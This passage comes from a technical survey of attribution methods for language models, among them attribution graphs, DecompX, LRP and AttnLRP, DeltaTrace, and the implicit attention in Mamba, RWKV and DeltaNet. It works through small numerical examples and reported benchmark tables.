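Attribution graphs apply the same kind of path sum to smaller units than tokens and heads. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) replace a model's feedforward blocks with a trained substitute made of features, each of which tends to respond to one recognizable concept. The nodes of the graph are the active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the output logits, and error nodes, which hold the part of the original blocks' output that the features fail to reproduce. Each edge is the source's direct linear effect on the target, and the edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation function.

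These raw edges are signed and satisfy conservation. To rank nodes by their total influence, however, Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values and divide the edges into each node by their sum. With $\hat A$ as the resulting matrix, they add up paths of every length:

$$B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat A)^{-1} - I$$

A node's influence is its entry in the row of B for the output logit, or the average of its entries in the rows for several logits, weighted by the logits' probabilities. The paper also mentions setting negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values.

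An invented graph shows how much this choice can affect the result. A logit receives 6 from feature F and 4 from feature G. F receives 6 from an earlier feature P, −3 from another feature Q, and −1 from an error node. G receives 1 from Q and 1 from the error node. The last column divides each signed edge by the sum of all signed edges entering the same node.

| Source | Influence with absolute values | Influence with negatives set to zero | Signed share |
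|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.36 | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| Q | 0.38 | 0.20 | −0.70 |
| Error node | 0.26 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

With absolute values, Q's influence is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 through F and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 through G, for a total of 0.38. Q therefore ranks above P, although its net effect is to lower the logit.

The ranking determines which nodes a reader sees, because Ameisen and colleagues then prune the graph, keeping the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the summed influence. In the example, F and G have influences of 0.6 and 0.4, and the total is 2. With absolute values, pruning keeps F, G and Q and removes P, the strongest source of support, whereas setting negatives to zero keeps P and removes Q instead. A real graph has far more nodes, so one deletion matters less, but the choice of normalization affects pruning in the same direction.

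A second pass scores each remaining edge by its normalized weight times the influence of its target, and keeps the edges that account for 98% of the total. Together, the two passes typically reduce nodes about 10-fold and edges about 500-fold. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to balance detail against readability.

Two scores for how complete a graph is also use this normalized influence. The replacement score is the share of influence that traces all the way back to the prompt's embeddings instead of ending in error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the most influential nodes is accounted for. On one prompt, completeness was similar for a graph built with features that can write to many layers (0.80) and one built with features that each write to one layer (0.78), but their replacement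 scores were 0.61 and 0.37.

For pruned graphs, the deleted nodes count as errors. The table shows the results for another prompt, in which the model completes an acronym.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A completeness of 0.70 means that the graph accounts for 70% of the unsigned, normalized influence, not 70% of the logit. Because the influence is unsigned, a node that opposed the output can raise completeness as much as one that supported it. Completeness also does not cover why the heads attended where they did, because the graph takes the attention weights as given.

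Ameisen and colleagues checked the influence scores by removing features. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between one feature's influence on another and the effect of removing it was 0.72. This is good evidence that features with high scores have large effects. But because influence has no sign, the test used the absolute size of each effect and could not show whether a feature had helped or hindered.

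### Dividing by the absolute total or the net

Later papers still use the absolute-value procedure. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the same normalization and path sum to diffusion models, where a graph typically has about a thousand nodes and 100,000 edges before pruning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses non-negative, row-normalized scores for graphs whose nodes are prompt and generated sentences. In the paper's tests without row normalization, values exploded along the paths until only one generated sentence looked important. When negative values were also kept, repeated sign changes erased the influence of key prompt sentences.

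If the absolute inputs to every node sum to 3, the total weight of 12-step paths is $3^{12}$, or about 530,000. With normalization, it stays at 1. This justifies normalizing to keep scores stable, but it is weaker support for discarding signs, because some positive and negative contributions may really cancel in the model.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, argues that absolute totals make predictions look far more complicated than they are. He split the logit of the predicted token into contributions from single feedforward units and single channels of attention heads. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net contribution in its favor. A prediction depended on 3,000 to 200,000 components when measured against the absolute total, but only on dozens when measured against the net.

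Suppose the supporting contributions total 8 and the opposing contributions total 7, so the net is 1 and the absolute total is 15. A set of components must supply 13.5 to reach 90% of the absolute total, but only 0.9 to reach 90% of the net. The second set is much smaller, but it leaves out all of the opposition and most of the support, which are assumed to cancel.

Oskin tested that assumption by intervention. In a model with GPT-2's architecture, 53 components supplied 90% of the net for one prediction. The model still produced the same token when Oskin kept just eight at the predicting position and set every other feedforward unit and attention channel there to zero. Eight random components were not enough in any of 115 predictions. The other positions still ran in full, so the eight components were sufficient only given what the model had already computed about the earlier text. When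 Oskin traced a prediction's sources all the way back, they made up 1% to 3% of the model.

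## Exact linear reconstructions and what they hold fixed

Rollout and ALTI reduce each layer to a table of numbers before combining layers, which discards the direction of every vector. An exact linear reconstruction keeps the vectors. It writes the model's output on one text as a sum with one term per input token.

### Freezing the non-linear steps

A transformer would be linear if it had no softmax, no division in its normalization layers and no nonlinear activation functions in its feedforward blocks. After the model has run on a text, an analyst knows what each of these steps produced and can treat those values as constants. Each attention head then outputs a sum of value vectors with fixed weights, normalization only rescales by a fixed divisor, and each activation function multiplies its input by a fixed slope.

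There is more than one way to choose that slope. Swish, a common activation function, multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the input. For an input of 2, the output is about 1.76. A line from the origin to that point has a slope of 0.88. The tangent at the same point has a slope of 1.09 and an intercept of −0.42. If token A supplied 3 of the input and token B supplied −1, the two lines give:

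| Line | Token A | Token B | Intercept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the origin | 2.64 | −0.88 | | 1.76 |
| Tangent | 3.27 | −1.09 | −0.42 | 1.76 |

Both methods are exact, but they attribute different amounts to the tokens. For an input of −2, their slopes have opposite signs (0.12 and −0.09), so they give opposite answers about which tokens raised the output and which lowered it.

### DecompX: carrying each token's vector through the model

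Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, split every hidden vector in BERT into parts, one for each input token:

$$x_i = \sum_k x_{i\leftarrow k}$$

Here $x_{i\leftarrow k}$ is the part of the vector at position i that comes from token k. Before the first layer, each position contains only its own token. Each layer then updates the parts as follows.

1. The attention block moves parts between positions with its frozen weights: $z_{i\leftarrow k} = \sum_h\sum_j \alpha_{ij}^{(h)}\, x_{j\leftarrow k} W_V^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}$. Token k can therefore reach position i through any position j that already holds some of it.
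2. The residual connection adds the part that was already at position i.
3. LayerNorm subtracts each part's own mean and divides all parts by the standard deviation of the whole vector.
4. The feedforward block multiplies each part by its first matrix, then by the slope of the line through the origin, then by its second matrix.
5. Another residual connection and LayerNorm treat the parts in the same way.

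At the end, the parts pass through the classifier, which gives each token one signed number per label. The numbers for a label sum to its score.

Modarressi and colleagues measured comprehensiveness by replacing the highest-ranked tokens with mask tokens. The table gives the results for film-review sentences (SST-2), inference (MNLI), question answering (QNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain).

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
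|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

When the model saw only the 10% of tokens that each method ranked highest in SST-2 sentences, its accuracy fell by 2.6 points with DecompX, 7.3 points with the next-best method that tracks vectors, and 15.6 points with the best gradient method.

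Part of this lead probably comes from the signs. ALTI scores are never negative, and Modarressi and colleagues scored the gradient methods by the length of each token's gradient vector, which is also unsigned. These methods can rank a token highly because it opposed the predicted label, and masking that token raises the label's probability. DecompX performed worse when the researchers left out the classifier and ranked tokens by vector length than when they left out the feedforward blocks or the biases. But keeping the vectors seems to help by itself, since even an unsigned version without feedforward blocks and biases did better than a comparable method that multiplied one table per layer.

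### Where the bias terms go

Many layers add a learned constant, the bias, that belongs to no token. DecompX can drop these constants, but then the scores no longer sum to the output. Its other option divides each bias $b$ among the tokens, giving token k the share

$$\omega_k = \frac{|b\cdot z_k|}{\sum_n |b\cdot z_n|}$$

where $z_k$ is the token's part just before the model adds the bias. A token whose part is long and closely aligned with the bias, in either direction, gets a large share.

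An invented one-dimensional example shows that this can reverse a ranking. Two tokens contribute 1 and −3, and the bias is 12.

| Treatment of the bias | Token 1 | Token 2 | Bias term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it | 1 | −3 | | −2 |
| Keep it separate | 1 | −3 | 12 | 10 |
| Divide it among the tokens | 4 | 6 | | 10 |

Token 2 opposed the output but ranks first after the division because the formula uses absolute values. In the DecompX experiments, including the biases changed the masking results only slightly. Modarressi and colleagues still recommend including them for readers, because the biases set the zero point that separates supporting tokens from opposing ones. Without them, BERT's separator markers also got disproportionately large scores.

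Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, kept the biases in a term of their own. Their method covers decoder-only models and writes the logits at position i as

$$z_i = \sum_{k\le i} z'_{i,k} + b_i$$

Like DecompX, it freezes the attention weights and the normalization divisors, but it replaces the activation functions with tangents and puts their intercepts in $b_i$. This bias term is different for every text because it passes through the same frozen weights, divisors and slopes as the tokens.

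To score token k, Oh and Schuler subtract $z'_{i,k}$ from the logits, apply softmax, and measure how much the log-probability of the next word falls. One run of the model gives every token's score. The scores for successive output words can be added to explain a phrase. The scores are not additive over input tokens, because the softmax comes after the subtraction. They also differ from the effect of deleting the token, because all the frozen quantities still come from a run in which the model saw it.

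In a 125-million-parameter OPT model, these scores correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradient norms over more than 180 million data points. Attention weights were closest to the scores in the first layer, where the hidden vectors had not yet mixed. A known weakness of gradient norms is that they approach zero when the model is almost certain of the next word, however much it relied on the context. As in the dispute over attention, weak correlations do not show which score is more faithful. Oh and Schuler used their scores to study which context words matter, and found that the models relied mainly on words that often occur together, and less on grammatical links or repeated references to the same thing.

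### One matrix per token

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, avoided the bias problem by choosing models whose linear layers have no biases, among them Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The output vector is then a sum with nothing left over:

$$y = \sum_i J_i^{+} x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of token i and $J_i^{+}$ is the matrix Golden calls the detached Jacobian. An ordinary Jacobian contains the gradients of every output number with respect to every input number, and multiplying it by the embeddings does not reproduce the output. Golden computed the gradients while treating the RMSNorm divisor, the attention weights and the nonlinear part of each activation function as constants. This leaves the output unchanged, and the gradients then describe a linear map from the embeddings to that output.

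For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the reconstruction error was about one millionth of the output's variation in 32-bit arithmetic and about one thousandth in 16-bit arithmetic. The matrices are valid only for that exact prompt, and Golden warns that they would be extremely different even at nearby points in embedding space.

Each matrix is large (3,072 by 3,072 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama). Because $J_i^{+}x_i$ is a vector, an analyst still has to choose a direction to measure it along, such as that of the predicted word, before ranking tokens. Golden mostly studied the matrices themselves and found that a few directions dominated each one. Many of these directions corresponded to words related to the prompt or its continuation, such as "bridge" and "Golden". In a pilot test, adding a matrix computed from "The Golden Gate" to a middle layer made a model continue "Here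 is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. This result suggests that the matrices capture something the model can use, but the test did not examine how they attribute the output to individual tokens.

### One product, three exact answers

A reconstruction error of one in a million shows that the arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that the frozen quantities should receive no credit. For example, if a model multiplies 2 from token 1 by 3 from token 2, freezing the 2 gives an exact reconstruction that credits the whole product, 6, to token 2.

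| Rule | Token 1 | Token 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze token 1's factor | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Freeze token 2's factor | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Split equally | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Effect of deleting the token | 6 | 6 | 12 |

All three rules reproduce the output exactly, but they rank different tokens as the most influential. Deleting either token removes the entire 6, so the two deletion effects sum to 12. Conservation requires the scores to sum to 6, so no rule can satisfy it and also match both deletion effects here.

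Transformers contain many such products. An attention head multiplies a weight by a value vector, and freezing the weight gives all the credit to the token that supplied the value. Liang and colleagues describe a passage that names the playwright William Shakespeare and the composer William Walton, and a question about "the author of the play". To the extent that this phrase works by steering attention towards Shakespeare's name, a method with frozen attention weights gives it no credit. Llama's feedforward blocks multiply the output of a Swish function by a second, linear branch. Golden's method freezes the whole Swish output, so the linear branch likewise gets all the credit.

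### The cost of a frozen divisor

Normalization causes a different error. Dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives an output of 0.6 along the first axis. If the divisor is frozen at 5, the component (3, 0) gets a score of 0.6 and (0, 4) gets a score of 0, since it does not point along the first axis. But removing (0, 4) leaves a vector of length 3, so the output rises from 0.6 to 1. The component was lowering the output by lengthening the vector, and its score of 0 does not include this effect.

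*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measures this error in GPT-2 Small for attention heads rather than tokens. A head's direct effect is the change in the correct next token's logit from subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and rerunning the last LayerNorm. The frozen version, called direct logit attribution, reuses the original divisor. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average gap between the two was 49% of the average size of the direct effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%).

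They repeated the measurement on a version of GPT-2 without layer normalization, made by replacing the divisors with constants, one layer at a time, and continuing training so that the model could adapt. This raised its prediction loss only slightly. The gap necessarily fell to 0%, because the last step was now linear and the two calculations were the same. A control model that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm had a gap of 58%, so the training itself did not remove the error.

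The 49% figure measures the size of the errors, and the heads might still rank in roughly the same order despite them. Some of the error may also be a shift common to all logits, which would not change the model's probabilities. However, this test covers only one normalization layer, while reconstructing the whole model freezes two in every transformer layer.

Attribution patching estimates the results of activation patching by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two prompts' vectors. Researchers had blamed LayerNorm for much of its inaccuracy, but on 480 prompts like the one about Mary and John, the estimates were no closer to the measured effects in the model without LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues conclude that other non-linear steps are probably responsible, so treating normalization accurately would not be enough to make gradient estimates reliable.

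### Passing relevance backward

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and works back. It assigns the output's value, as "relevance", to the last layer and hands it down layer by layer until it reaches the tokens. In a linear layer, each output number $z_j$ is a sum of contributions $z_i w_{ij}$ and a bias. Its relevance $R_j$ is divided in proportion to them:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

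In practice, a small constant keeps the denominator away from zero. If an output of 10 is the sum of 6 from one input, 3 from another and a bias of 1, and its relevance is 5, the inputs receive 3 and 1.5 and the remaining 0.5 goes to the bias. The bias's share never reaches a token, so the token scores sum exactly to the logit only if the model has no biases.

LRP passes relevance through an activation function unchanged, which has the same effect as the line through the origin in DecompX. *XAI for Transformers* extended LRP to transformers by freezing the attention weights and the normalization divisor. This version therefore freezes the same quantities as DecompX, and apart from the biases, both must give the same token scores. LRP runs the frozen model backward instead of forward, which takes less compute when explaining only one output. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved in *A Close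 Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that one can compute LRP as the gradient multiplied by the input, after marking the frozen quantities as constants.

AttnLRP, a later variant, does not freeze the attention weights. Whenever two quantities are multiplied, it assigns half the relevance to each. The half assigned to the attention weights continues through the softmax to the queries and keys, so a token can receive credit for influencing where the model attends.

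| Method | Attention weights | Normalization divisor | Feedforward blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | Frozen | Frozen | Not traced back to tokens |
| LRP | Frozen | Frozen | Traced back |
| AttnLRP | Receive half the relevance | Frozen | Traced back |

Arras and colleagues compared these methods on 29,000 sentences in which the model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. They explained the difference between the two verbs' logits and checked how highly each method ranked the verb's subject. The table gives the average of one divided by the subject's rank, so 1 means the subject always came first.

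| Method | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| LRP | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Random scores | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

ALTI-Logit did best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP on Llama 3, both by clear margins. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal. In the Llama heatmaps they inspected, ALTI-Logit also gave a high score to the start-of-text marker, which is often an attention sink. A method's success on one model family is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

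Scores also depend on the evidence labels. An earlier benchmark marked the first subject in the sentence as the evidence, even when it belonged to a different verb. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 Small with those labels and 0.81 with the corrected ones. Even with correct labels, the benchmark measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Where relevance and deletion disagree

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a flaw in the rule that splits products equally. For example, a model that computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 can start by multiplying 2 and 3 or by multiplying 3 and 4.

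| Calculation | Token 1 (2) | Token 2 (3) | Token 3 (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Effect of deletion, either way | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The placement of the brackets determines whether token 1 or token 3 ranks first, even though it does not change the function. To see if this happens in a trained network, You et al. built a small image classifier with linear attention, which let them regroup the matrix products freely because it has no softmax. The AttnLRP scores for the two groupings had a correlation of 0.79, although the predictions were identical. In standard attention, the softmax between the products prevents this regrouping, so the experiment does not show how much the problem affects ordinary transformers.

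Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both groupings, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with the effects of deletion. A method can therefore pass the grouping test without being faithful.

You et al. then used BERT classifiers to compare AttnLRP with the version of LRP that freezes attention weights. In the table, "agreement" is the correlation with leave-one-out scores, which they obtained by masking one token at a time. "Separation" is how much better the prediction is preserved when the lowest-ranked tokens are removed first than when the highest-ranked are removed first.

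| Method | SST agreement | SST separation | IMDb agreement | IMDb separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| LRP with frozen attention | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On short SST sentences, freezing the attention weights more than doubled the agreement with leave-one-out, with most of the gain coming from the middle and later layers. You et al. attribute the lower agreement without freezing to AttnLRP's softmax rule, which uses a local slope and can miss the large change from removing a token. They also point out that softmax produces equal, non-zero weights when all its inputs are zero, so the rule can spread relevance over tokens that provided no evidence.

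But agreement with leave-one-out is a questionable target. On the long IMDb reviews, the leave-one-out ranking had less than half the separation of either LRP version, probably because long reviews repeat their evidence. On SST, freezing the attention weights makes LRP better at estimating the effect of deleting a single token, but AttnLRP separates the tokens slightly better when many are deleted.

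### Relevance for positions

Transformers also need information about each token's position. Older models add a learned position vector to each token's embedding. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) argues that this vector should receive its own relevance. If a number entering the first layer is the sum of 3 from the token's embedding and 1 from its position vector, and its relevance is 8, the embedding should get 6 and the position vector 2. A method that reports only the embedding's share omits the other 2, so its scores no longer sum to the output.

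Most recent models instead rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. In each layer, Bakish and colleagues assign the rotation half of the relevance that AttnLRP sends to the rotated queries and keys. They then compute a token's final score by adding the positive relevance of its embedding to the positive relevance of its position in all layers. A method that freezes the attention weights sends no relevance to the queries and keys, so it cannot assign any to these rotations.

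The table gives the area under a curve that tracks the model's output as tokens enter in order of their scores. Higher is better.

| Scores | Llama-2-7B, film reviews | Llama-3-8B, multiple choice | Llama-3-8B, next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.559 |
| Position only | 0.771 | 0.374 | 0.557 |
| Both combined | 0.796 | 0.377 | 0.562 |

Scores that used only the relevance of positions came close to AttnLRP and beat it on the multiple-choice questions, which is good evidence that the relevance reaching the positions carries information. The improvement from combining the two is less clearly due to the positions. When Bakish and colleagues removed the step that collects positive relevance separately in each layer, the film-review score dropped from 0.796 to 0.759, below that of AttnLRP. Discarding the negative values also means that the final scores need not sum to the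 output, although the propagation rules satisfy conservation.

Whether a token's score should include its position depends on what the reader wants to know. Deleting a token removes the word and its position together, so a combined score suits a deletion test. Separate scores for the word and its position are better for finding which words supplied the content of an answer.

### DeltaTrace: conserving a measured difference

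The methods so far divide up the value of an output. DeltaTrace, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, divides up a difference between two runs. In the reference run, an end-of-sequence marker replaces every prompt token that the analyst wants to explain. Both runs score the same stored response $y$, and the quantity to explain is

$$\Delta F = \log p(y \mid \text{original prompt}) - \log p(y \mid \text{reference prompt})$$

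DeltaTrace uses the values from both runs to write the change in each model step's output as an exact weighted sum of the changes in its inputs, without freezing anything at its original value. For an activation function, the weight is the slope of the secant, the line between the two points. Suppose a function squares its input, which is 1 in the reference run and 3 in the original. The output changes from 1 to 9, so the secant slope is 8/2 = 4. The tangent at 3 has a slope of 6 and would wrongly predict a change of 12.

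For a product $uv$, both factors may change at once. DeltaTrace multiplies the change in each factor by the average of the other:

$$\Delta(uv) = \bar v\,\Delta u + \bar u\,\Delta v$$

In the 2 × 3 example, a reference of 0 for both factors gives each token 3. With a reference of 1 for both, the product changes by 5, and token 1 gets 2 of that and token 2 gets 3. Both results are exact, but they depend on the reference.

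In an attention head, this rule divides the change between the weights and the value vectors. The softmax then needs a rule of its own. If $p_i$ are the attention weights and $a_i$ the scores that enter the softmax, then

$$\Delta p_i = \ell_i\,(\Delta a_i - \overline{\Delta a}), \qquad \ell_i = \frac{\Delta p_i}{\Delta \log p_i}$$

where $\overline{\Delta a}$ is the average of the score changes, weighted by $\ell_i$. A token gains attention only if its score rises by more than this average, which reflects the competition between tokens that share a fixed total.

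DeltaTrace treats normalization similarly. In the earlier example, with (3, 4) as the original vector and (3, 0) as the reference, the output falls by 0.4 from the reference to the original. DeltaTrace attributes all of this fall to the second component, whereas freezing the divisor would attribute none of it to that component.

A single backward pass combines these weights until it reaches the embeddings. Token i's score is

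$$A_i = \langle m_i, \Delta e_i\rangle, \qquad \sum_i A_i = \Delta F$$

where $\Delta e_i$ is the change in its embedding and $m_i$ holds the accumulated slopes. The scores sum to the measured difference because every step preserves the total. They are signed, and an analyst can add them up over sentences or passages.

Conservation still leaves some choices open. A token's score is its share of the joint effect of replacing all the chosen tokens, which can differ from the effect of replacing that token alone. In the product with a reference of zero, each token gets 3, but replacing either one removes 6. The equal split also depends on how the factors are grouped. With a reference of zeros, the rule gives 6, 6 and 12 for (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 for 2 × (3 × 4), as AttnLRP's rule does.

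Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with six other methods on Qwen3-8B, using 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. Besides leading in RISE, it had the lowest (best) MAS on 11 tasks. Its closest competitor was usually FlashTrace, a 2026 method that traces the importance of sources back through a long response in repeated steps. The table compares the two on five tasks, with recall measured in the top 10% of tokens.

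| Task | RISE, FlashTrace | RISE, DeltaTrace | MAS, FlashTrace | MAS, DeltaTrace | Recall, FlashTrace | Recall, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up 2 keys | 0.068 | 0.072 | 0.163 | 0.118 | 46% | 67% |
| Look up 4 keys | 0.113 | 0.145 | 0.194 | 0.201 | 40% | 47% |
| Look up 8 keys | 0.352 | 0.429 | 0.427 | 0.605 | 8% | 14% |
| Find 8 values of one key | 0.183 | 0.116 | 0.248 | 0.172 | 20% | 25% |
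| Mathematics problems | 0.349 | 0.232 | 0.446 | 0.332 | | |

DeltaTrace's largest gain in RISE was on the mathematics problems. It also had the highest recall of all seven methods on the six lookup tasks and on four tasks that required following variable assignments. Recall involves no deletion, so the marker that DeltaTrace shares with the deletion test cannot have inflated the recall results directly. Over 16 examples, DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds, compared with 12.2 for FlashTrace, and used less memory.

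On tasks with several keys, FlashTrace had better (lower) deletion-test scores than DeltaTrace on RISE with two, four and eight keys, and on MAS with four and eight, even though the test uses DeltaTrace's own reference marker. But DeltaTrace found more of the planted evidence on the same tasks. With eight keys, both methods placed close to 10% of the evidence in the top 10% of tokens, about what a random ranking would achieve.

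## Recurrent models rewritten as attention

Most recurrent layers in recent language models update a fixed-size state with a linear formula, so the state can be unrolled into a sum over earlier tokens. This sum gives the layer's implicit attention matrix.

### Linear attention with and without a denominator

Softmax attention compares a query with a key by taking the exponential of their dot product. Linear attention uses the dot product of two transformed vectors instead, $\phi(q_i)\cdot\phi(k_j)$. As Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, explain, the layer can then store all earlier keys and values in one matrix $S$, add to it at each token, and read from it with the current query:

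$$S_i = S_{i-1} + v_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top, \qquad y_i = S_i\,\phi(q_i)$$

Starting from an empty memory, $S_i$ is the sum of all the terms added so far. The output is therefore

$$y_i = \sum_{j\le i} \big(\phi(k_j)\cdot\phi(q_i)\big)\, v_j$$

and the number in brackets is the implicit attention weight of token j at position i.

A layer can also divide the output by the sum of these weights, which it can compute from a running total of the transformed keys. Weights of 1, 3 and 4 at one position become 0.125, 0.375 and 0.5. As long as $\phi$ produces no negative numbers, the sum is positive, so dividing by it doesn't change how the tokens in a row rank.

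The denominator affects column averages. If every weight before division is 1, all columns have the same average until division gives early tokens the same advantage from short rows as in softmax attention. Part of the advantage of early tokens in attention matrices therefore comes from normalization inside the model.

### Unrolling Mamba

Mamba divides its hidden vector into channels and gives each channel its own small state. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unroll the part of the layer that updates this state, known as the state-space core. For one channel with input $x_t$ and state $h_t$, the core computes

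$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Mamba calculates $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ from the current token, so it can decide at each step how much to keep, write and read. The state after one token is $\bar B_1x_1$, and after two tokens it is $\bar A_2\bar B_1x_1 + \bar B_2x_2$. Continuing in this way gives the coefficient of token j at position i:

$$\tilde\alpha_{ij} = C_i\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i}\bar A_k\Big)\bar B_j$$

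This is the product of an output coefficient, the decay accumulated since token j, and an input coefficient. The example below has one number in its state and a decay of 0.5 per step.

| | Input coefficient | Accumulated decay | Output coefficient at position 3 | Implicit weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Token 2 | −2 | 0.5 | 2 | −2 |
| Token 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The weights sum to 0.5, but the formula does not require that total. An output coefficient of −2 would reverse every sign and make the sum −0.5.

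If the state held only one number, later positions could rescale the weights of tokens 1 and 2 but never change their ratio, because every later step multiplies both by the same factors. In Mamba, the state of each channel holds several numbers that decay at different rates, and $\tilde\alpha_{ij}$ is the sum of one product for each number. The model can give an older token the largest weight again by reading more from a number that decays slowly.

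Each channel has its own matrix. Ali and colleagues compare a small image model with 384 channels per layer to a transformer of similar size with three heads per layer. They average the channels' weights to get one matrix per layer. This average can hide a token's contribution. Suppose a token has weights of 1 and −1 in two channels, and its inputs there are 2 and −2. It adds 2 to both outputs, but its average weight is zero.

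Ali and colleagues also adapt attention rollout to Mamba by adding the identity matrix to each layer's averaged matrix. In a transformer, each row of attention weights sums to one, so this gives the residual connection half the total. In Mamba, the residual connection's share depends on the size of the implicit weights. If a row sums to 0.1, the residual connection gets ten times as much credit as all tokens together. This ratio is unrelated to the lengths of the vectors that the layer adds.

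### RWKV's denominator and its gate

RWKV, another recurrent design, keeps a denominator in its core. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, rewrite an early version of it. In each channel, the weight of token j at position i is

$$\hat\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{-(i-1-j)w + k_j}}{Z_i}\ \ (j<i), \qquad \hat\alpha_{ii} = \frac{e^{u+k_i}}{Z_i}$$

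where $w$ sets how fast older tokens fade, $u$ adjusts the weight of the current token, and $Z_i$ is the sum of all the numerators in the row. The exponentials are positive, so the weights are positive and sum to one, as in softmax attention. If all keys and $u$ are zero and $w$ halves a token's weight at each step, the third row is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4).

RWKV then multiplies the result by a gate between 0 and 1. With a gate of 0.1, the row becomes (0.02, 0.04, 0.04). As in softmax models with gated heads, dividing the row by its new total would restore the original numbers and hide that the layer was nearly off.

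### When a later token erases an earlier one

Plain linear attention never removes anything from its memory. If a text states that a code is 41 and later that it is 73, both values stay stored under similar keys, and a query for the code returns a mixture. DeltaNet corrects for this by checking what the memory already returns for the new key and writing only the difference. Gated DeltaNet, which Qwen3.5 uses, also lets the whole memory fade. With $\kappa_i$ for the transformed key, $g_i$ for the share of memory that the layer keeps and $\beta_i$ for the strength of the write, Cerruti and colleagues give the update as

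$$S_i = g_iS_{i-1} + \beta_i\big(v_i - g_iS_{i-1}\kappa_i\big)\kappa_i^\top$$

Collecting the terms that contain the old memory gives

$$S_i = g_iS_{i-1}\big(I-\beta_i\kappa_i\kappa_i^\top\big) + \beta_i v_i\kappa_i^\top$$

so each new token multiplies everything stored before it by $g_i(I-\beta_i\kappa_i\kappa_i^\top)$. Unrolling this gives the implicit weight of token j:

$$a_{ij} = \beta_j\,\kappa_j^\top\Big[\prod_{n=j+1}^{i} g_n\big(I-\beta_n\kappa_n\kappa_n^\top\big)\Big]\phi(q_i)$$

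where the factors run from left to right in the order of the text.

Suppose two tokens write different values to the same key of length 1, nothing fades, and a later query matches that key.

| Layer | Weight of token 1 | Weight of token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention without a denominator | 1 | 1 |
| DeltaNet with write strength 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| DeltaNet with write strength 1 | 0 | 1 |

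At full strength, the second write cancels the first completely. Token 1's column in the implicit attention matrix can therefore have large values until the second write and values near zero afterward.

Keys that partly overlap can produce negative weights. Suppose tokens 1 and 2 have keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), both are written at full strength, and the query is (0, 1). Token 1's key is perpendicular to the query, so plain linear attention would give token 1 zero weight. In DeltaNet its weight is −0.48, because the second write subtracted part of token 1's value along token 2's key, which overlaps with the query. Token 2's weight is 0.8.

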